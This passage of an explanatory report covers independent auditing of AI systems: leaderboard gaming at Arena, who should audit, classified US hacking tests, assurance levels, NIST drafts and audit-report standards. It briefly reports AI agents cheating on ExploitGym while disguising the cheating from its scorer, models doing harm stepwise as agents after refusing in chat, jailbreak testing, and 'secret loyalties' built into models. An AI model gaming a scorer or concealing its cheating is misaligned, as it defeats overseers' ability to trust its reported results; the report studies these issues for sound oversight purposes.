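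Since September 2025, Arena has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to fill that role. Its new alignment ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena publicly ranks the models of companies that may also be its customers.

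Arena's *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* also offers tenure-track faculty in the United States up to $50,000 per project, and some projects may get access to Arena's data. Arena (2026) lists the first seven projects, at Stanford, MIT, Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and New York University. In the Carnegie Mellon project, Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas ask whether developers can easily game Arena's ranking. Arena deserves credit for funding a project that could embarrass it, but researchers who hope for another grant or need Arena's data have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

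### How a ranking's rules can favour some developers

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclose this. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its competitors.

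"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner was usually lucky with its voters. The inflation depends on the number of versions and on the standard error of each score, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true value on average if the errors are normally distributed.

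| Equally good versions tested | Standard error of 14 points | Standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 8 |
| 27 | 28 | 10 |
| 50 | 31 | 11 |

Both columns are realistic. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, quotes a score with a margin of 27 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 14. It also calculates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by around 11 points. LMArena objects that some of the study's larger figures, of 100 points or more, came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

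On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) of their comparisons. That is 51.6% for a lead of 11 points and 64% for a lead of 100, so LMArena's figure would matter only between closely matched models. The company adds that new votes after the release gradually remove the error, and that a developer who picks the version people truly prefer is using the ranking as intended.

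The two sides also disagree about several other findings:

- **Equal treatment.** Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few developers. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as capacity allows. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI.
- **Data.** Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena's users and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.
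- **The value of the data.** In an experiment, training on Arena's data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena-style requests. LMArena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to votes by people.
- **Removed models.** Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly left the comparisons, although the official list named only 47. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

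LMArena makes a good case that private testing has only a small lasting effect on the scores of released models, but its defence of equal treatment is weaker. The company says large developers submit more models because they make more. This also gives them more chances and more data, so a rule that is the same for everyone can still favour them.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for instance to three. LMArena promised neither, but said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

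Hacking benchmarks have the same weakness when developers run them privately. A company can try several scaffolds or versions on ExploitGym and announce the best result. Outsiders could correct for this only if the company registered its runs in advance and published all of them.

### Universities, nonprofits and company teams

The best argument for universities is that they can let others check their work. Academics advance by publishing, and they can release tasks, code and results that a commercial auditor would want to keep private. TamperBench's team can report that every model failed without needing anyone to buy an audit. The main weakness of universities is that they can rarely examine a closed model in depth without the developer's help. A platform that becomes valuable may also leave the university, as Arena did, and its operators then need paying customers.

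Nonprofits can specialise in auditing and hire full-time staff without selling anything to developers. Their weakness is that they depend on donors as well as on companies for access. A useful example of disclosure is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI promotes outside audits and works on standards for them but does not conduct audits. (Its proposed assurance levels grade how much confidence an audit justifies.)

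Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its named donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company. Current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives, have also donated.

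These donors have different interests. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards, so it could benefit if customers come to expect audits. An employee of an AI company may want more accountability but also own shares in the company. Because AVERI names its main donors, readers can look for signs that its recommendations favour them. AVERI also has no audit customers to please.

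Company security teams know the systems best, can test them continuously and can fix what they find. Embedded assessors see much of the same evidence and can challenge the team's conclusions. The main weakness is that the company still decides which assessors to admit, and usually what they can study and publish. This arrangement is better for finding flaws than for reassuring the public, because a company has good reason to find holes in its own defences but less reason to publicise them.

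### What nine regulated industries do

Stein and colleagues looked to other industries for evidence on who should audit AI. Their nine cases are aircraft certification, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, medical software, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, electricity grids and government contractors. They rated each case on seven criteria. The last column shows the ratings for cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

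| Criterion | Measure | Nuclear cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length and completeness of international standards | Medium |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Rating in a national risk register | High |
| Public concern | Google News results over five years | High (43 million) |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High (1,500) |
| Cost of checking claims | How invasive the audit is | Medium |
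| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classification | High |
| Rarity of the skills | Salary of a specialist | Medium ($122,000) |

The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares, in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and six or seven companies of equal size score about 1,500. Concentration matters because a public body can audit a few large companies itself, but would struggle to inspect every new radio.

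Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were high or uncertain, claims were expensive to check and information was sensitive, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft certification. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many products or firms to check and a mistake does less harm.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. The first is to decide whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor independent of the company. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build them most efficiently. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

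For the most advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information, such as searching a model's internals for dormant hacking skills. Private firms under public oversight could run ordinary benchmarks and audit both governance and security in the narrow sense of keeping intruders out.

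The recommendation on security is open to question. Stein and colleagues themselves call audits of AI companies' security sensitive, and in their nuclear case public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence. They allow for exceptions, and protecting the most capable models' weights would be a strong candidate, because an auditor's notes on how to get into the servers would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

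Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body auditing AI in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. They based the estimate on the size of the American industry, $25 billion in 2024, and acknowledge that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. They suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods, which would give academics a role without requiring a university to run a permanent inspectorate.

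The comparison shows who audits in each industry, but not whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement is likely to be effective if the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's risks. There are only nine cases, and they differ in many ways, so history or politics could also explain much of the pattern. Stein and colleagues also observe that in several industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and could then leave more of the auditing to private firms.

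### The classified American tests

The United States has begun a version of what Stein and colleagues recommend. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2, 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

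Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

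This arrangement has advantages over an academic benchmark. NSA staff have security clearances and know how real attacks work. Developers cannot train on classified questions, as they can on CyberGym's. The government does not need a developer's fees, and it can warn hospitals and power companies about what it finds.

The secrecy extends beyond the questions. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials about the framework, but that the White House announced no agreements and did not disclose how it would evaluate models. The framework excludes open models, which outsiders can test themselves.

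In August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On September 1 it sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. In the organisation's view, the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

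The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the documents it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

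The refusal covered 30 records with 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government argued that releasing classified material could cause "grave damage to national security".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order is the record that the government cites on the framework's legal authority. It withheld this as confidential legal advice and internal deliberation.
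- The other 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

In the index, the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had finished the rules. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal by early December.

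It is reasonable to keep test questions and descriptions of unrepaired flaws secret. There seems to be less reason to withhold which kinds of ability the tests cover, what a developer can do if it disputes a result, or which law the programme is based on. If the government published this information, outsiders could judge the process without seeing the test questions.

### Can a government be a neutral auditor?

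Officials may also have their own interests. In August 2026, a federal judge found that the government's attempts to punish Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling did not concern the hacking tests, but a company in a dispute with the government would have reason to worry about giving it an unreleased model and accepting a result the company cannot publicly contest.

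Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, warn that an administration could press a company to build a "secret loyalty" into a model, so that it favours the people in power. The executive branch would have no incentive to look for such a loyalty, and it has a lot of leverage over companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and other departments control chip exports and competition cases. A company might also slant its model without being asked, in the hope of faster approval.

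Dillingham and colleagues do not report that this has happened. Their argument is about incentives, and it applies to administrations of either party. They want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models government offices use and publish the results where possible. Until then, they want outside researchers to audit the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Universities could do some of these audits now, although the team that found the hidden objective in the auditing game had the model's weights and training data.

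State auditing can be less secretive than this. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of how GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network. But a government institute without legal powers depends on companies' cooperation as much as a nonprofit does. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the UK institute illustrate this dependence.

In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute. In principle, an institute that combines a state role with a university can offer researchers academic careers and the freedom to publish, while its official status helps it get access and steady public money. It could also have the problems of both hosts if the ministry controls what it publishes and the university lacks secure premises. To judge whether it has these strengths or weaknesses, an outsider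 would need to know who appoints the director, who can block a report, and whether companies have to cooperate.

### The case for accredited firms

Private assessment firms already check computer security for thousands of businesses, and they can hire faster than a ministry or a university. Avani Desai, chief executive of one such firm, Schellman, criticises the White House accord for promising outside assessment without defining who is qualified or what independence requires (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

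Desai gives an example of a conflict of interest in which a firm helps design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Accreditation, in which an outside body checks an assessor's competence and impartiality, could add assurance. Desai accepts that neither AI specialists nor traditional assessors are qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

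Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain customers if accreditation became the norm, and some of its nonprofit and academic competitors might lose work. Her point about the accord is still correct and easy to check, and the rule against assessing one's own designs would restrict firms like hers too. Her commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how much accreditation would achieve than to doubt her point or the rule.

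Accreditation does not change who chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen was an established accounting firm, but its professional qualifications did not prevent its failure as auditor of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A LessWrong commenter compares today's AI assessors to Andersen, which the commenter says stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose.

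The timing of accreditation also matters because some of the methods are still unsettled, as Ajeya Cotra argues. Accreditors could reasonably start with what assessors already know how to check, such as who can access the servers that hold a model's weights. An accredited opinion on whether a model would deceive its developer would suggest more certainty than the science supports.

### Separating payment from the choice of auditor

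The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to let companies pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse with four functions:

1. It would oversee the firms that audit AI.
2. It would accredit auditors who meet minimum standards.
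3. It would collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use them to finance audits and help new auditors enter the market.
4. It would assign an accredited auditor to each audit.

Suppose a developer wants an audit of how well it protects its weights. Today it might invite three firms to bid, and each would know that the developer could respond to a harsh report by hiring another firm next time. Under the proposal, the developer would pay the clearinghouse, which would select the firm. The auditor's next job would then depend on the clearinghouse rather than the developer.

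Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But this is also a problem for their proposal, because an administration that could pressure an agency might also pressure a clearinghouse. Published rules for assigning auditors, or random selection from qualified auditors, would make interference harder.

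The central idea has experimental support from another field. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Esther Duflo and colleagues examined pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

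The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would have worked. A second measurement of a chimney's emissions gives a clear answer. Rechecking whether an agent crashed a program would be about as easy, but rechecking a judgement about a company's overall risk would be much harder.

The opt-in fee is the proposal's weakest part. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join. A company could also accept the assigned auditor and still limit what the auditor sees.

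### Where people disagree

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems. They disagree about what should replace that arrangement, and the evidence is uneven.

**Does payment by the developer spoil an audit?** Desai thinks professional rules can protect an assessor's independence, while Garcia and Siegel Singh want to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Enron and Gujarat cases both support the second view. Nobody appears to have tested either view on AI audits. Researchers could do so directly by giving the same model to auditors chosen by the developer and auditors assigned by a neutral body, then comparing their reports.

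Refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because unpaid assessors can still depend on access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says his group could survive without official relationships with AI companies, which makes it easier for Redwood to criticise them.

**Should the government run the most sensitive tests itself?** Governments in the nine industries often run tests themselves when the risks are high, but the comparison doesn't show that this produces better audits. The American programme shows that a state can set up classified tests within months, but also that it may keep the rules secret as well as the questions. Since outsiders cannot see the results, they cannot tell whether the NSA's tests are better than ExploitGym.

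Shlegeris distinguishes reports based on facts readers can see from reports that draw public conclusions from private evidence. The second kind lets a company share more with the assessor, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. An assessor who lacks evidence can give the company a low score, which rewards openness but can make the assessor look uninformed. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

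Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should both test the system and judge the risk, because breaking into a server and weighing a company's whole safety argument require different skills. Brundage would rather combine the skills in one team, with people from an audit firm, a security testing firm, a nonprofit and perhaps a university. There is little evidence on which approach works better for AI. Cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants are a precedent for dividing the work.

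A divided system would give universities a clearer role. They could build tests and publish facts about models without having to certify that a company is safe. Whoever made the final judgement would still need to check how each test worked and whether the developer had published all of its runs or only the best one.

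## Standards for audits and for auditors

Two auditors can examine the same AI system and disagree because they tried different attacks, saw different records or had different reasons to be lenient. Standards can reduce such differences. For an assistant that answers a company's email, a standard could govern any of three things:

- **The AI system.** The assistant must never send a file outside the company without the user's approval.
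- **The audit.** The auditor must try a minimum number of attacks, have a person check a sample of the automated verdicts, and report every run.
- **The auditor.** The firm must employ people who can devise such attacks, and must do no other business with the assistant's maker.

A certificate for the assistant is worth little if the auditor tried only three easy attacks or helped to build the product.

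### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Evidence | Example of a conclusion it permits |
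|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with the option to switch off filters; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Repeats of some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, a check that customers get the audited model | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
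| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, tests of the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat |

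The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would miss deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the team. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment, but not by a company that had secretly corrupted the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues include AAL-4 for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI.

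The requirements for auditors also rise with each level. Disclosing conflicts of interest is enough at AAL-1. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, so a firm paid by the developer could not reach this level however much access it had.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The AAL-1 figure may be low for work that relies heavily on AI models, because METR's team used tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices in a six-day investigation at OpenAI.

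### Correct findings that mislead

The higher levels exist largely to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. The auditor is right about the part examined but wrong to treat it as a guide to the whole company. They describe four kinds:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model and misses a riskier one. An audit of OpenAI's public models in July 2026 would have missed the internal model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.
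- The company changes the system after the audit, for instance by connecting the email assistant to a payment service.
- Parts that are safe alone become unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps when it works as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they change.

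### The level that current audits reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and noted that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They thought AAL-2 could become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the necessary methods.

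The agreements of autumn 2026 go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but none appears to meet all the conditions of AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic is close to an employee's, which resembles AAL-2 or better. But its first assessment, published about a month after the arrangement began, covered one subject, and Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. Transluce can read OpenAI's written safety arguments, a feature of AAL-2, but it has only six weeks and a handful of models, which fits AAL-1.

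A typical university black-box test falls below AAL-1. The Oulu team's jailbreak test, for example, used no internal documents, interviews or unreleased versions, and it examined models rather than companies. These limits do not make its findings less reliable. The team could correctly report that a model gave harmful help in 16 of 25 conversations, but it could not draw conclusions about how the developer manages risk.

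More access to the model would not change this. TamperBench used the full weights of 21 models, the kind of access that AAL-3 requires, but this revealed nothing about the developers' decisions or security. A university can, however, supply the tests that an AAL-1 or AAL-2 auditor runs.

Brundage and colleagues use "black-box" for AAL-1 access that includes the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Casper and colleagues would call that grey-box access.

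### International guidance on automated tests

The levels include little guidance on how to run a test well. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators practical advice on this. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the UK and Japan.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can recognise insecure code. Under the guidance, the work would go roughly as follows:

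1. The evaluator writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. Spotting a flaw and repairing it are different skills, so they need separate scores.
2. The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of their questions, and rejects any that are too easy, too hard or likely to have been in the model's training data.
3. The evaluator fixes the scoring rules, and then tries different instructions and settings to bring out the model's real ability. A model may fail only because it misunderstood the question.
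4. The evaluator writes the code, runs the test, keeps a record of the results and looks for errors.

The third step resolves an apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy. Auditors must always score every model the same way, but they need to give identical instructions only when testing which model copes better with a particular instruction. If the aim is to learn the most each model can do, identical instructions may put one of them at a disadvantage.

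The guidance also advises evaluators to compare automated verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. The Oulu team went further and checked every verdict. Such checks catch scoring errors, but automation may also lead evaluators to measure what a program can score easily instead of what matters.

The guidance leaves out most of the work that university security platforms do. It does not cover red teaming, how to build a new test or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. CyberGym and ExploitGym are agent tests and AVISE is a red-teaming tool, so their designers can use the general principles but will not find a complete procedure. The guidance also does not help an auditor decide whether a score is good enough.

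### NIST's unfinished testing standard

The network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, which accepted comments on it until March 2026. In its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

NIST is also preparing a formal standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the plan in its *Outline* (2025), NIST writes a "zero draft" with public input and submits it to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC, the joint work of two international standards bodies. If the international subcommittee on AI takes it up, members negotiate the final text, and NIST has no more say than any other contributor.

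Work on NIST's testing standard has been slow. NIST's consortium of outside organisations set up a task group for the draft in May 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On July 30, NIST still listed the standard as a "draft outline", although a companion document on public descriptions of models and datasets had become a full draft. NIST does not appear to have published a fuller version of the testing standard by early December.

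The standard's main contribution may be consistent vocabulary. In the outline, evaluation is the general term, and testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, whereas validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A reminder system that does exactly what a hospital's contract specifies but is useless to deaf patients would pass verification and fail validation. Brundage and colleagues instead use "verification" to mean confirming a developer's claim, so the word could describe different work in two audit reports.

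NIST does not plan to prescribe particular tests, because it considers the field too changeable. It has put more specific material into separate drafts:

- In August, NIST proposed a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports.
- On November 9, NIST (2026) published draft terminology for attacks on AI agents and defences against them, meant to inform later security standards. Comments are open until December 18.
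- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, seeks comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the federal government's current term for AI.

All three were drafts when NIST released them, so an auditor who cites one should give its date.

### Tests on hidden data

Specialists call it contamination when a model has seen a test's answers during training. If a model can really solve a share p of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a share m, chosen at random, its expected score is

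m + (1 − m) × p

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has memorised 20% of the public answers would score 68% on the public tasks (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). It would score about 60% on hidden tasks of the same difficulty, and the 8-point gap would reveal the memorisation. But the hidden set has to be large. With 400 public and 400 hidden tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points, so chance would seldom produce a gap this big. With 100 of each, the standard error is 6.8 points, so the same gap is weak evidence.

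In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to test models on data that their developers have never seen. Researchers and other data owners each contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs every model on the same data, scores them all the same way, and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Contributors learn how well leading models do their task, and developers can compare their models with others.

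AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but will accept very few outside tests or models in the first of four phases. The initial subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. None concerns security. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others, and that a published score is not an endorsement.

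A university group could offer AITE a collection of unpublished software flaws. CyberGym's existing tasks would not qualify because they are public. A test for agents would also require a secure environment for them to work in, often for hours.

NIST has no model to promote, which should make it easier to trust than a developer. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions, so independent reviewers would still need to inspect the data from time to time.

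### What a report must state

An audit card is a standard summary that accompanies an evaluation. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed the format in 2025. It has six headings: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the method, the auditor's access and resources, how the process was protected from interference, and who reviewed the work.

ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, gives a more detailed list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper for the international network. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If an AI judge scored the answers, evaluators should also report which model it was, what instructions it had, and how thoroughly people checked it.

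ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED adds that if another model scores 87, the intervals overlap and there may be no statistical reason to prefer it. This is right for those scores but unreliable as a general rule. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had overlapping intervals on ExploitGym, yet the task-by-task results gave Mythos Preview a clear lead. Reports should therefore include results for each question, or at least the number of questions on which two models' results differed.

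Some details should stay out of public reports. ISED distinguishes between what to disclose to the developer, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the public. For a jailbreak, the developer might get the full conversation to fix the flaw, while the public gets only a general description. ISED also recommends keeping part of every benchmark private to guard against contamination.

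ExploitGym's best published result in May 2026, Mythos Preview's 157 successes on 898 tasks, does well against ISED's list but has gaps.

| What ISED asks for | What Wang, Schiller and colleagues give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and kind of use | Whether an agent can exploit a known flaw, with the company's filters off | An agreed score above which a model is too dangerous |
| Method | A secret flag as proof, and an AI judge that people checked on a sample of runs | The number of tasks that have a solution |
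| Model and settings | Two hours and one attempt per task, with an extra file of instructions | A comparison with GPT-5.5 under identical conditions |
| Uncertainty | How many tasks both leading models solved, which is enough to calculate an interval for the lead | How much the score would vary if the model tried every task again |
| Conflicts of interest | The companies' roles, including Anthropic's part in these runs | A repeat of the runs without Anthropic |

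The most important missing figure is the number of solvable tasks. If a third of the tasks were impossible, Mythos Preview's 17.5% score on the whole set would mean it solved about 26% of the possible ones. The researchers are not really at fault for the missing danger threshold, because they built a benchmark and an auditor or regulator would have to set the threshold.

Reports should disclose what the company refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, as accounting standards already allow.

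### Who vets the auditors

Even a complete audit report may come from an auditor who lacks the skills or independence to do the work. The UK government has treated this partly as a problem of building a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to using AI. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of this market, and the roadmap explored ways to support their quality.

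Many firms sell audits, so a hospital buying one needs a way to judge a firm's competence that doesn't rely on its sales pitch. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so it may not reflect current policy.

In the United States, the accounting profession is moving into AI auditing. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company announced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

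The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) reports that the certification combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is the AICPA's widely used type of report on how a service company protects data. According to Fieldguide (2026), a company that holds the certificate, AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents and covers data protection, limits on what agents may do, resistance to attack and error prevention.

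Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord, was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor and carried out Fieldguide's certification. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the scheme. An agent's certification is separate from the accreditation of the firm that tested it, so a buyer should ask for evidence of both.

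The scheme's independence is also open to question. As an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company has good reason to want demanding tests, because it would have to pay for failures the tests missed. But it also benefits when more companies seek certificates, which gives it a reason to keep the standard achievable for them. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had its own AI agent certified and is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1. Companies that must meet a standard often know best what is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping some requirements out of it.

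These certificates mostly concern AI agents that businesses buy and sell. For auditors of the most advanced developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme, with different grades and specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, which is also still a proposal, would both accredit auditors and choose one for each job.

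Strict accreditation could exclude universities. An academic group may be the best in the world at one kind of attack but have no insurance, quality manager or secure office. Specialist accreditation would help. So would the arrangement Brundage and colleagues suggest, in which an accredited lead auditor hires specialists and takes responsibility for their work.

### Is it too early for standards?

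Critics worry that setting standards early would lock in weak methods, and the university results are good evidence for this. A regulator that had adopted the Oulu team's fixed-script jailbreak test would have passed all three Llama models, which did badly once an attacker model adapted the script. A standard built around CyberGym would also have become outdated quickly, since the best systems solved most of its tasks within about a year.

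Companies and models can also learn to satisfy a fixed rule without meeting its purpose. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming, and OpenAI's agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to ExploitGym's scorer.

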